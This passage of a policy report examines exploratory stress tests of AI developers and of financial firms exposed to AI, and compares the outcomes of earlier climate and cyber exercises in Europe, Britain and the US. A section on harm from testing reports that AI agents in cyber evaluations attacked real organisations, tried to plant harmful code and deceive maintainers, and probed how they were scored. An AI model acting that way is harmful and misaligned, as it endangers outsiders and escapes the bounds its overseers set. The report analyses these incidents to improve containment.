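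METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected how hard it argued over removals. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. A public authority with a legal right of access would have less reason to be so tactful. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

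The US Commerce Department's voluntary agreements with the five major American developers give it enough access to run such an exercise. The three newest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, cover testing before and after release, and developers may provide versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The department could run an exploratory exercise under these agreements by giving all five developers the same tasks and deadline.

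### Harm from the test itself

Running an exercise on an AI agent carries a risk that a bank's hurricane exercise does not, because an agent working through an imaginary attack can attack a real organisation if it has a way to reach one. This happened in several places in July 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Among other things, the agents tried to get harmful code into public software and to deceive its maintainers. The most serious attempts failed, one because a human reviewer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

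Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort and left material in public that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent, so the rates of 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol do not measure each model's risk.

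The agents did not need to break out of AISI's test environment to reach the internet, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capability. Its staff had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. Mistakes in some of the task prompts made the problem worse by leading the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. These mistakes cannot be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct prompts. AISI could not establish when, or whether, the agents had distinguished real people from parts of the test.

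On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

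No developer faced a penalty for a poor score in AISI's runs, but this did nothing to protect outsiders from the agents' actions. If an authority sends five developers a task with a faulty prompt, it may be partly responsible for what their agents do. The terms of the exercise should specify in advance who is responsible for damage to outsiders, and the promise of no consequences should not cover that damage.

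### A running order

AISI's July runs compared a new simulated network with an existing one, so they were partly a trial of a test environment. A dry run can evidently do as much harm as the exercise itself. The steps below are therefore ordered so that containment, the power to stop and the list of people to inform are settled before any model runs.

1. **Agree access.** The agreement should identify the exact version of the model, the records that the developer will keep and the terms on which it can leave. NIST had participants in its pilot sign an agreement on the transfer of software, access credentials and AI-generated data, which NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* lists among the pilot's documents. Before the exercise starts, the authority should pick one recent run of the model at random and ask for its full log. The step has failed if the developer cannot produce the log,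 or if the fingerprint in it belongs to another version.

2. **Contain the test environment.** Agents should have no route to the live internet, and staff should download any necessary tools in advance. The program that scores the test should be out of the agents' reach, and so should anything left over from other runs. The specimen instruction sheet required a closed network only with the safeguards off. It should require one throughout, because version B tests whether an attacker can get round the safeguards, and the network has to hold if the attacker succeeds. The instructions should also tell the agents what is off limits, but the containment must not depend on their obeying. A single connection to an unapproved address is a sign of failure, even if it does no damage.

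3. **Name who can stop the exercise.** Each site needs someone on duty, at night too, who can cut off every run without asking the test team. AISI ended its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the alert came up to three days after the first unsanctioned action. General security monitoring raised it, and AISI is now building monitoring that watches an evaluation while it runs. The authority should rehearse a stop and time both the detection and the shutdown. If the person on duty has to phone for permission, or learns of a staged breach only from the next day's logs, the arrangement doesn't work.

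4. **Settle whom to tell about a dangerous finding.** AISI informed GitHub, the platform where much of the activity took place, before publishing its report, and contacted other affected parties. It was also working with Anthropic and OpenAI and planned an outside review by METR. The report was public by 5 August, when the software developer Simon Willison linked to it (Willison, 2026), eight days after the alert. In a common exercise the other participants belong near the top of the list, because they may be running the same faulty task at that moment. A finding that would help attackers, such as a reliable way round a safeguard, should go first to the developer and the responsible security agency. The plan has failed if a victim hears of an attack from a journalist, or if one developer is still running a task a day after another stopped it as unsafe.

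5. **Do a dry run.** A human expert should complete every task by the intended route, which would expose missing files and impossible instructions. Staff should then try a few tasks on a familiar model with different time and token limits. Two people should mark the same transcripts without seeing each other's labels. The institutes in the joint exercise took a similar precaution, keeping the judge models' verdicts off the human annotators' sheets. The tasks are not ready if the expert gets stuck, or if the two markers disagree about more than, say, one transcript in ten. The authority should then rewrite the tasks or the definition of success, and repeat the dry run.

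6. **Repeat some tests independently.** After the developers have replied, the authority should choose 10 of the 40 government tasks and run each of them six times on the developer's frozen model. Suppose the developer reported 24 successes in its own 60 attempts at these tasks. Chance would seldom make the authority's count differ by more than about 10, so a count of 30 would be unremarkable and a count of 45 would need an explanation. A large gap that neither side can explain means that the developer's other results are not yet usable. The step also fails if the developer has already retired the model, so the access agreement has to oblige it to keep the frozen version available until the authority has finished.

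## Running the exercise on financial firms exposed to AI

An exercise on financial firms takes the AI model as given. The authority asks what would happen to banks, insurers and funds, and to the markets they trade in, if the model failed, helped an attacker or led many firms to act alike. Britain plans one such exercise for 2027 and is considering another.

### From a parliamentary complaint to a plan

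In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Committee noted that neither the Bank of England nor the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests. It recommended that both do so. The regulators had told the Committee that they dealt with AI problems as they occurred and that existing rules offered enough protection.

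In the first official answer, a parliamentary reply of 3 February, Livermore (2026), in *Financial Services*, said the Bank intended to study the economic effects of AI adoption under various scenarios to decide what future stress tests should cover. In April the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), replied to the Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* and rejected its description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". As CNA reported, she said the Bank was already running scenario analysis and simulations, and was working with foreign counterparts on how AI agents might affect trading. The tests would focus on herding, in which many traders sell at once because they react to the same event in the same way.

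The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" and directed her criticism at the Treasury. The Treasury had not yet brought any large AI or cloud company into the Critical Third Parties regime, which lets the authorities regulate suppliers that the financial system depends on. She might have pressed the Bank harder. A simulation run by the Bank's staff can show how herding might develop, but the firms have to take part to show whether a particular bank knows what its agents would do, or could keep payments going without its cloud supplier.

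At the end of June, Breeden said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and signalled for the first time a need for rules specific to AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). In October, the Chancellor asked the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to consider the risks from frontier models and agents and to build on its system-wide exercise, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026).

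### How the system-wide exploratory scenario works

In the system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England asks different kinds of firms what they would do in the same market shock, because one firm's attempt to protect itself can hurt others.

Hedge funds often borrow through repo, a short-term loan secured on a bond. So do liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes use to match their investments to the pensions they owe. In the first exercise, the Bank asked both kinds of fund how they would respond if the dealers who lend to them cut back. Many said they would have to close the positions they had financed with repo, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). A dealer that lends less makes itself safer. But if the funds then sell government bonds to repay their loans, bond prices fall and every other holder of those bonds loses money,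 which the dealer could not have foreseen from its own accounts.

The second exercise, now under way, covers private markets, where funds buy companies or lend to them outside the stock and bond markets. It proceeds in stages:

1. **Gathering information.** The Bank launched the exercise in December 2025 with 46 institutions, 17 of them managers of private equity and private credit funds. These 17 reported their investments in more than 520 companies.
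2. **Setting the scenario.** The Bank published an economic shock that runs until 2030. By then, half of the private loans in the exercise will fall due, so companies will have to find new lenders during the stress.
3. **Asking for reactions.** In Round 1, each participant works out how the shock would affect it and says what it intends to do.
4. **Combining the answers.** The Bank adds the reactions together across all the sectors to see whether British companies could still raise money. It will share interim findings after Round 1, which lets participants compare what they assumed about the market with what everyone's plans would do to it.
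5. **Publishing the result.** The Bank expects to issue the final report in the first half of 2027, without information on individual firms.

The scenario already includes AI. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that it assumes a global supply and geopolitical shock that causes a deep recession, in which AI companies lose value and AI development is held back. The exercise therefore examines AI as an investment that can lose money, and will reveal little about what happens when an AI agent trades badly.

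The next system-wide exercise might do that. In October 2026 AI was one of the subjects under discussion for it, but the Bank had not decided, according to unnamed sources cited by Claims Journal. The timetable is a drawback, because the private-markets exercise will have taken more than a year from launch to final report, and worries about AI widened while it was running. An AI exercise would need a narrower subject and a much shorter timetable.

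### Ten agents that sell at the same time

Suppose ten firms each use an AI agent to manage a portfolio of shares. Each agent will sell £100 million of shares once prices have fallen by a set amount, its trigger. Bad news then lowers share prices by 5 per cent, and each £100 million sale lowers them by a further 0.5 per cent of the starting price.

When the triggers vary, the first agent sells after a fall of 5 per cent, the second after 6 per cent, and so on up to 14 per cent for the tenth. The first agent's sale takes the fall to 5.5 per cent, which is too small to trigger the second, so the selling stops. If all ten agents have a trigger of 5 per cent, they sell £1 billion between them and the fall reaches 10 per cent.

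However, variety does not always help. The second row of the table shows a thinner market, in which each sale lowers prices by one percentage point.

| Effect of each £100 million sale | Triggers from 5% to 14% | All triggers at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | One agent sells, total fall 5.5% | Ten agents sell, total fall 10% |
| 1 percentage point | Ten agents sell in turn, total fall 15% | Ten agents sell at once, total fall 15% |

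In the thinner market, each sale lowers the price just enough to trigger the next agent's sale. Varied triggers stop a chain of sales only if each sale moves the price by less than the gap between one trigger and the next. Otherwise they only slow the chain, which may still give buyers time to come in or an exchange time to suspend trading.

No single firm could have calculated the fall of 10 per cent, because none knew that the other nine had the same trigger. Each could estimate that its own sale would add half a percentage point to the fall, so each would have planned for a fall of 5.5 per cent. Competitors do not tell each other their triggers, but the Bank can learn them by asking all ten firms.

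It then has a reason to ask them a second question. Suppose three of the firms learn that the fall would be 10 per cent, and reply that they have a loss limit at 8 per cent and would have to sell another £100 million each. Those sales would increase the fall to 11.5 per cent. None of the three would have mentioned its limit in the first round, because each expected prices to stay well above the level that would trigger it. In the Bank's climate exercise, too, the most useful second-round question was about what competitors would do.

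The Bank of England would also need participants who might buy, because an exercise that included only the ten sellers would overstate the fall in prices. The Bank cites evidence that hedge funds bought some of the government bonds that LDI funds were selling during the LDI crisis, and suggests that two groups exposed to different shocks can absorb each other's sales. It warns that both groups may sell if lenders tighten terms for them at the same time.

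### When a firm cannot say what its agent will do

The example assumes that every agent has a known trigger. An agent built on a large language model may not have one. It reads news and prices and decides each time, so the firm can only guess how it will react. That guess may be no better than a bank's loss estimates from a poor climate model. Two firms could also give different answers in good faith even though their agents run on the same model and would behave almost identically.

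The Bank is working on a partial remedy with the London centre of the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks. Their Project Logos aims to let central banks observe, rather than guess, how agents based on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. But a generic agent lacks the instructions, data and trading limits that each firm gives its own, and these could easily matter more than the model. To include them, firms would have to connect their own agents to the simulated market without giving them access to a real one.

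An AI round could ask each participant for the following (the list is invented):

- the model behind each agent that can place trades, the company that supplies it, and the cloud company that runs it;
- the firm's own forecast of what the agent would do in the scenario, written before any test;
- the log of ten runs of the agent in the simulated market, all with the same starting conditions;
- the name of the person who can stop the agent, and how long a rehearsed stop took.

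The forecast and the log are most useful together. If a firm predicts sales of £100 million and its agent sells between £80 million and £120 million in all ten runs, the firm understands its agent reasonably well. If the agent sells nothing in four runs and £400 million in the other six, the firm doesn't, even though the average of £240 million looks ordinary. The Bank could also compare firms' logs, much as *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* proposes to measure the similarity of models that receive the same extreme signal.

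For now, such an exercise would mostly concern the future. The Bank of England says that trading firms use the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and seldom let them trade on their own. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank and the FCA, which describes only the firms that replied. Of the 105 that answered in full, 80 per cent had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. There is a case for running the exercise before autonomous trading spreads, while supervisors can still influence how firms set it up. The Bank could use the results to study possible behaviour, but not to estimate the amount of selling that AI would cause today.

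### Testing whether firms can recover

Firms are already exposed to cyberattacks, which makes the Bank's other instrument, its cyber and operational resilience stress test, more urgent. The Bank describes a severe disruption, and firms work out which of their services would stop and how quickly they could restore them. Capital does not help much here, because a bank with plenty of it can still leave its customers unable to pay their rent if its computers are down.

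The 2027 test will include a scenario involving frontier AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), which cites the Bank's November Financial Stability Report. The Bank will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond and restore services, and how the disruption could affect financial stability. Two exercises lead up to the test. In October, a group of firms and authorities simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. In December, the financial authorities plan to rehearse how they would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. This rehearsal is sensible because an authority that has never practised may be the slowest part of a recovery.

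In its July report, the Bank of England described three ways in which frontier AI could change cyber risk. In the best case, defenders use AI to find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them. In the worst case, attackers get powerful models quickly, firms adapt too slowly and the backlog of known but unrepaired weaknesses grows sharply. In the middle case, large firms protect themselves well, but an attack on a smaller shared supplier stops several of them at once.

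Even the best case involves a great deal of extra work. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually publishes fewer than five vulnerabilities a month. In May 2026 it published 26, most of which frontier models had found. Suppose a bank can safely test 10 patches a week and its suppliers start to send 50. After four weeks it has a backlog of 160. The bank can leave those weaknesses open, or it can install the patches untested and risk causing an outage. A good scenario would include such an outage, because a firm that prepares only for attackers may overlook the risk.

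The scenario with a shared supplier most needs a common exercise. Suppose three banks use the same cloud company, and each has shown in its own tests that it can restore payments in 6 hours with that company's help. The authority's limit is 12 hours. An attack then hits all three banks, and the cloud company has only enough engineers to help one at a time.

| | Recovery time in its own test | Recovery time when all three fail |
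|---|---|---|
| First bank in the queue | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Second bank | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Third bank | 6 hours | 18 hours |

The third bank misses the limit by 6 hours even though its own test was sound. It could not have known how many other customers would call the cloud company at the same time, or where it stood in the queue. If the Bank of England had collected three separate returns, it would have seen three results of 6 hours and no sign of a problem. The Bank has to ask each participant which suppliers its recovery depends on, and then ask each supplier how many customers it can help at once.

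The Critical Third Parties regime matters for that last question. A bank has to answer its supervisor, but a cloud company or an AI developer may not have to unless the Treasury has designated it. In April a Treasury minister told the Committee that the government expected to make the first decisions this year. Without designation, the Bank would depend on the supplier's goodwill to find out whether the third bank's plan works.

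Reuters reported that the Bank's November report cited recent outages at Microsoft and Google in warning against reliance on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). But a bank that runs the same AI model on two cloud providers would still lose both copies if the developer withdrew the model because of a safety problem. Firms that rely on a few frontier models to find and repair their weaknesses could all lose that defence at once, possibly during an attack. The 2027 scenario would be more informative if it included a day on which every participant lost access to the same model.

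The Bank also has to decide what it can promise. Existing rules require firms to be operationally resilient and manage their suppliers, and draft guidance now out for consultation explains how those duties apply to cybersecurity, as Business Quarter reports. A firm that learns from the exercise that it needs 18 hours to restore payments therefore still has to deal with the problem, whatever the Bank has said about the result. The Bank could honestly promise that a slow recovery in the exercise brings no penalty by itself, and that the firm gets a fixed period to repair the weakness before ordinary supervision takes over.

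### Why these results say little about the model

An exercise of either kind can show which suppliers firms share, how long recovery takes and how firms would probably react, but not whether the underlying AI model is safe. For example, all three banks might restore payments within the limit after an attack, while the model used to plan it remained available to anyone who could bypass its safeguards.

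The Bank needs tests of the models to set its own scenarios. To judge how severe a plausible attack could be, it draws on AISI's finding that the latest models can complete simulated attacks on small company networks. Those networks had no active defenders, so the result does not show that a model could break into a well-protected bank. If the Bank writes a scenario in which the attack succeeds anyway, it learns how the firms recover but not how likely the attack is. If AISI later finds that models can defeat active defenders, the Bank should make the next scenario harsher, even if every firm coped well with the last one.

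## What followed the exercises in Europe, Britain and the United States

The Bank of England has not yet run its AI exercises, so their effects are unknown. Since the earlier climate exercises ended, the ECB has imposed financial penalties on two banks for missing climate deadlines, the Bank of England has rewritten its climate expectations for banks and insurers, and American regulators have withdrawn their climate guidance. These cases should show whether exploratory exercises prepare the way for binding rules.

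### The euro area: from a guide to daily penalties

In 2020 the ECB published a guide to how it expected banks to manage and disclose climate and environmental risks. In 2022 it ran the stress test and a thematic review of how banks handled these risks in their strategy, governance and risk management. It then wrote to all the banks it supervises directly, giving each a series of deadlines for meeting its expectations. It announced this in November 2022, four months after publishing the stress test results.

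The deadlines in feedback letters were not legally binding, but when a bank missed one, the ECB adopted a binding decision that set a date and a charge for each day of delay after it. The ECB first imposed such a charge on the Spanish bank ABANCA (ECB, 2025) and later imposed a much larger one on the French bank Crédit Agricole (ECB, 2026).

| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
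| Deadline in the decision | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Days late | 65 | 75 |
| Total charge | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Average charge per day | About €2,900 | About €100,700 |
| Charge announced | 10 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 |

The ECB considers the seriousness and length of the breach and the bank's daily turnover, so the 35-fold difference in the daily charge probably reflects mainly the size of the two banks. Central Banking's *ECB fines Spanish bank for not complying with climate rules* described ABANCA's charge as the ECB's first financial penalty over environmental requirements.

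Both banks had failed to complete an adequate materiality assessment, in which a bank works out which climate and environmental risks are large enough to matter to it. A bank with many mortgages near a river, for example, would have to judge whether floods could cause it serious losses. The charges were for inadequate work, so a bank that had done the assessment properly and found very large risks would have owed nothing under this requirement.

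Crédit Agricole replied that the penalty concerned only timing, not its climate commitments, according to KnowESG's *ECB Fines Crédit Agricole €7.6 Million in Climate Risk Crackdown*. That plays down the ECB's finding that the bank had not sufficiently assessed its risks by the deadline.

The ECB announced the first charge 40 months after the test results and 19 months after the missed deadline. The threat of a charge seems to have worked much faster, since the number of days late suggests that both banks had met the requirement by mid-August 2024. A charge that grows daily gives a firm a reason to hurry long before the authority imposes it, which would matter a great deal with AI developers.

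It is hard to say how much of this the stress test caused. The ECB says that it identified the shortcomings in the thematic review and that the letters followed from that year's findings. Its power to charge banks by the day comes from a 2013 EU regulation, long before the guide or the test. It could have issued the same orders without a stress test.

The ECB also kept its narrow promise that the test would have no direct effect on capital through Pillar 2 guidance that year. The later measures it describes range from expectations to binding decisions and daily charges, but include no separate capital requirement for climate risk. The ECB had called the test a learning exercise, but within seventeen months of the results it issued a binding order on a closely related subject. An authority that may do the same after an AI exercise should tell developers before they join.

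Scenario analysis has since become part of ordinary supervision. In late 2025 the European Banking Authority, which writes common standards for EU bank supervisors, issued guidelines on how banks should use scenario analysis for environmental risks.

### Britain: firmer expectations and no new capital requirement

Britain's written expectations also came before its main exercise. In 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out how firms should manage climate risk. That year its stress test for insurers also included a first exploratory look at climate risk, according to the Bank of England's *Climate-scenario analysis and stress testing*. The main exercise, which covered banks as well as insurers, ran from 2021 to 2022.

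On the day of the results, Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, repeated in *Climate capital* (Woods, 2022) that the exercise would not set capital requirements, but added that it "clearly sheds light on that debate". He also said that the response would have been "quite different" if the results had suggested a fundamental threat to firms' solvency. The promise of no consequences therefore had an unwritten limit, as any such promise probably must, because no supervisor could learn that a large bank was about to fail and do nothing. Participants should be told about the limit before the exercise.

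Woods divided gaps in the capital rules into "regime gaps", where the rules leave out part of a risk, and "capability gaps", where the rules cover the risk but firms lack the data or models to measure it. His example of a regime gap was that some requirements consider only losses that could occur within a year, which he thought particularly ill-suited to a risk that builds up over decades.

Ten months later the Bank of England (2023) decided to keep the existing time horizons. Suppose a flood that would cost a bank £100 million has a 1 per cent chance of happening this year and a 3 per cent chance in 2045. A capital requirement with a one-year horizon reflects the 1 per cent now and rises as the danger grows, whereas one with a twenty-year horizon would make the bank hold capital against the higher risk today.

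The argument for a longer horizon is that climate risks may not grow smoothly. A sudden change in climate policy, for instance, could make capital requirements jump for many banks at once. The Bank answered that the horizon exists to give a firm time to raise new capital after a loss, and that firms would not clearly need more time after a climate loss than after any other. It could use stress tests to look for sudden jumps. A longer horizon would also raise requirements by an amount that nobody could yet justify, and might lead insurers to withdraw cover from some customers.

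The Bank also declined to require extra capital for loans to carbon-intensive businesses. It reasoned that the risk of these loans would depend on energy policies that governments had not yet settled, and might increase only after the period that capital rules cover. Woods had already argued that capital requirements were a poor tool for reducing emissions, pointing out that an EU discount on the capital needed for loans to small firms had little demonstrable effect on lending.

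The exploratory exercise contributed to these decisions mostly by showing what the Bank of England could not yet do. The Bank's list of obstacles to using climate scenarios to set capital included the wide variation in firms' modelling and the assumption that balance sheets would stay fixed for 30 years. A fixed balance sheet suits an exercise about existing business, but a capital requirement has to allow for changes in lending. An AI authority would face the same problem if it later wanted to base a release rule on an exercise with a frozen model.

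The Bank of England made no policy changes in its 2023 report, which the sustainability news site edie covered under the headline *Disappointing Bank of England delays climate risk related changes to frameworks*. But the Bank put some pressure on individual firms. Every bank and large insurer regularly assesses how much capital it needs, and the PRA now wanted each to explain how it had concluded that this amount covered any material climate risk. If a firm could not, the PRA would consider further action. The Bank also warned that a firm with poor controls might need more capital than one with good ones.

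The Bank ruled out another joint climate exercise "in the near-term" because firms needed time to act on the feedback from the first. In September 2025 its web page on climate stress tests listed no later exercise, and its Financial Policy Committee was still considering how to include climate risk in the ordinary tests.

#### The revised expectations of December 2025

On 3 December 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) replaced its 2019 statement with a more detailed one, *SS5/25* (2025). The PRA's *PS25/25* (2025) explains the changes. The draft statement received 59 responses, none of which challenged the case for regulatory action.

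The new statement is firmer. Firms should record every material climate risk in their register of main risks and show how scenario analysis results affect their business decisions. If a supervisor asks, they must produce their reasoning for calling a risk immaterial. They should also understand the assumptions and weaknesses in data they buy from vendors, which had been a problem for many participants in the climate exercise.

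The statement took effect at once, but firms had six months to compare their practices with it and write a plan for closing any gaps. Supervisors could ask for the plan once that period ended in June 2026. The PRA set no common deadline for carrying out the plans and told firms that the six months were for review, not implementation. A British bank with an inadequate materiality assessment therefore has to plan an improvement, while a bank under an ECB decision pays for each day of delay.

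The PRA also softened parts of its draft after firms objected.

| Subject | Draft | Final statement |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in data | Quantify it | Understand it |
| Missing data | Use conservative estimates | Use appropriate estimates and know their limits |
| Reverse stress tests, which start from the firm's failure and work back to what could cause it | Expected | Choose these, simpler sensitivity tests, or both |

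The change on missing data gives banks much less reason to collect it. Suppose a bank does not know whether 1,000 of the homes that secure its loans are in flood zones, and about 10 per cent of homes in the region are. Under the draft, a conservative estimate would have treated all 1,000 as exposed, so the bank could have greatly reduced its apparent risk by finding out where the homes are. Under the final statement, an estimate based on the regional average treats only 100 as exposed. An AI authority would face the same choice between treating an untested danger as serious until the developer tests it and accepting the developer's best guess.

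Pinsent Masons' *How to withstand PRA scrutiny* describes the result as a "materially higher supervisory standard", while BCLP's *Enhancing banks and insurers approaches to managing climate related risks* refers to "updated expectations". Both descriptions are fair. The PRA asks for more than it did in 2019, but it refused requests to specify the minimum a firm must do because it wants each firm to scale its response to its own risks, and without a stated minimum a breach is harder to prove.

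No separate climate capital requirement followed for banks or insurers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) confirmed that insurers' existing duty to hold capital against all quantifiable risks did not create a new climate requirement. The PRA can add to an insurer's requirement if the standard formula fits that insurer poorly, and climate risk could be one reason for the poor fit. Climate risk can therefore affect a firm's capital through a judgement about that firm, but no figure from the 2021 exercise determines the amount.

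Twenty respondents wanted firms to assess their own effect on the climate as well as the climate's effect on them. The PRA declined because its job is to keep firms safe and protect insurance policyholders. Limiting its role this way probably made the policy easier to defend, but an AI authority could not do the same, because much of the harm from a model would fall on people outside the company.

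### The United States: guidance that lasted two years

American regulators had also begun writing expectations before they ran their exercise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published draft principles for managing climate risk in December 2021, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) followed in April 2022. The Federal Reserve published its draft in December 2022, about six weeks before it released the instructions for its pilot.

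The three agencies issued joint final principles in October 2023 for institutions with more than $100 billion in assets. The six banks had sent in their pilot submissions by then, but the Federal Reserve did not publish its summary until 2024. Its staff may have drawn on the submissions, but the public could not have used the pilot's findings to judge the principles when they were issued.

The principles were guidance that imposed no legal obligations, and the agencies could withdraw them without going to Congress. In January 2025 the Federal Reserve left the central banks' climate network, which had supplied the pilot's transition scenarios, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Federal Reserve, FDIC Scrap Climate Risk Management Framework for Banks*. The OCC withdrew from the principles on 31 March. On 16 October all three agencies announced that they were rescinding the principles, after five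 of the seven members of the Federal Reserve's board had voted in favour. The Federal Reserve does not appear to have repeated the pilot.

#### The reasons for withdrawal

The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions* says the agencies withdrew the principles because their general rules already required banks to manage all material risks, and because separate climate principles could distract banks from other dangers.

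Bowman (2025), in *Statement on the Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management*, went much further. She argued that:

- the principles told banks to watch climate risks over indefinite periods and gave few details of the data they needed, so the burden could keep growing;
- predictions far into the future are too speculative to help a bank manage its risks;
- banks and their customers would pay for collecting the data, and banks might stop lending to some industries, which would then have to borrow elsewhere at a higher cost;
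- poorer communities could lose access to credit;
- examiners might come under pressure to apply the principles to small banks;
- regulators could use confidential supervision to pursue climate policy, which is outside the Federal Reserve's mandate.

One of Bowman's objections was that the principles looked too far ahead. She compared them with the ordinary stress test, which uses a two-year planning horizon, and with two liquidity rules that look 30 days and one year ahead. Her objection applies to some extent to the part of the pilot that followed climate policy for ten years, because the banks found little difference between its two scenarios. It applies much less to the hurricane part, which estimated how a storm would affect existing loans over a single year, so a supervisor who agreed with her about long forecasts could still have repeated that part.

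The evidence on lending is mixed. Banks in the ECB's test cut credit to high-emission industries, as Bowman feared American banks would, while banks in the French pilot lent more to companies in such industries but charged them higher interest rates. Neither study examined American banks or the effect of written principles alone.

Waller's (2025) two-word *Statement on Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management* reads "Good riddance." Cooley's *Federal Banking Regulators Rescind Guidance on Climate-Related Financial Risks* quotes his earlier, fuller explanation that climate risks were not "sufficiently unique or material" to deserve special treatment.

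#### The critics

In *Statement on the rescission of the principles for climate-related financial risk management*, Barr (2025) explained his vote against withdrawal. He argued that the risks had grown since 2023, citing Hurricane Helene, the California wildfires and the floods in central Texas. He also complained that the agencies had offered "literally no evidence" for abandoning the principles after only two years.

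Governor Lisa Cook took a milder position in *Statement on the Recission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management* (Cook, 2025). She wrote that banks benefit from stable and well-understood expectations, and that she expected large banks to keep monitoring their weather-related risks anyway. A bank with thousands of mortgages on the Gulf coast plausibly would, but banks are less likely to continue work that mainly helps the supervisor, such as estimating losses in a form that can be compared across banks.

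Campaign groups blamed politics for the withdrawal. Sierra Club's *Federal Bank Regulators' Withdrawal of Climate Risk Management Principles* (2025) called the decision reckless, and Americans for Financial Reform's *Regulators Cave to Banking Industry and Climate Deniers* (2025) accused the regulators of giving in to both groups. Bloomberg Government's *Fed, FDIC Withdraw Climate-Related Financial Risk Standards* (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed pressure from President Trump and Republican lawmakers.

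The record supports the view that politics mattered more than new evidence. Barr was right that the agencies' notice contained no data on what the principles had cost or achieved. Bowman wrote that they had created confusion and expense, but she gave no figures, and most of her statement repeated what she had written when she opposed the principles in 2023. By 2025, however, she was in charge of supervision and most of the board agreed with her. None of this makes her arguments wrong. Some firms in Britain also complained about cost, but the PRA had published an estimate that they could dispute.

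Neither the agencies' notice nor any of the four governors' statements mentions the pilot. Its design may be part of the reason, since it produced unverified estimates that nobody could convert into a loss in dollars. Such estimates could not help Barr show that the risk was large or Bowman show that it was small.

### Cybersecurity: a voluntary test that became compulsory

The EU's experience with cybersecurity is much closer to what supporters of exploratory exercises hope for. In 2018 the ECB published TIBER-EU, a common framework for testing financial firms with realistic attacks. Specialists first study which criminals or foreign states might attack a particular bank and how they work. Hired testers then imitate those methods against the bank's live systems, with only a few people at the bank aware of the test. Afterwards the testers and the bank's defenders review what happened, and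 the bank plans its repairs without being given a pass or fail.

Each country's authorities could decide whether to adopt TIBER-EU, and participation was generally voluntary. The EU passed the Digital Operational Resilience Act in December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. Under the Act, authorities select which firms must undergo such tests, normally at least once every three years. The Act requires the technical standards for these tests to follow TIBER-EU.

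The law requires the test and the follow-up but sets no passing score. The firm must give the authority a summary of the findings and its plan for repairs, and the authority confirms that the firm ran the test properly. This resembles the proposal that AI developers should have legal duties but face no penalties for poor results.

Three things made the step to compulsory testing easier than it would have been for climate risk. The tests had a concrete result, since the testers either reached the payment system or did not. A bank can usually repair each weakness itself, whereas it cannot make its customers publish their emissions. Banks also suffer real cyberattacks, so they could see for themselves that the tests were useful.

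In these respects, an AI developer's safeguards are more like a bank's cyber defences than its climate losses. A tester who finds a reliable way around a safeguard can demonstrate it, and the developer can try to block it. The chance that a model causes a catastrophe some years from now is much more like a 30-year climate projection. An AI exercise that included both would probably lead to enforceable duties for safeguards much sooner than for long-term risks.

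However, TIBER-EU was less exploratory than the climate exercises. Britain and the Netherlands already had similar schemes, so the ECB was spreading a method that others had tried. The EU also had wider reasons to legislate, including the many differences between national rules on technology risk. Even without TIBER-EU, it might have made some kind of test compulsory, though it would have had to design one.

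### The four cases side by side

| | Euro area, climate | Britain, climate | United States, climate | EU, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Powers held beforehand** | Binding decisions and daily charges, under a 2013 regulation | General powers over banks and insurers | General powers over banks | General powers over financial firms, but no EU-wide duty to run these tests |
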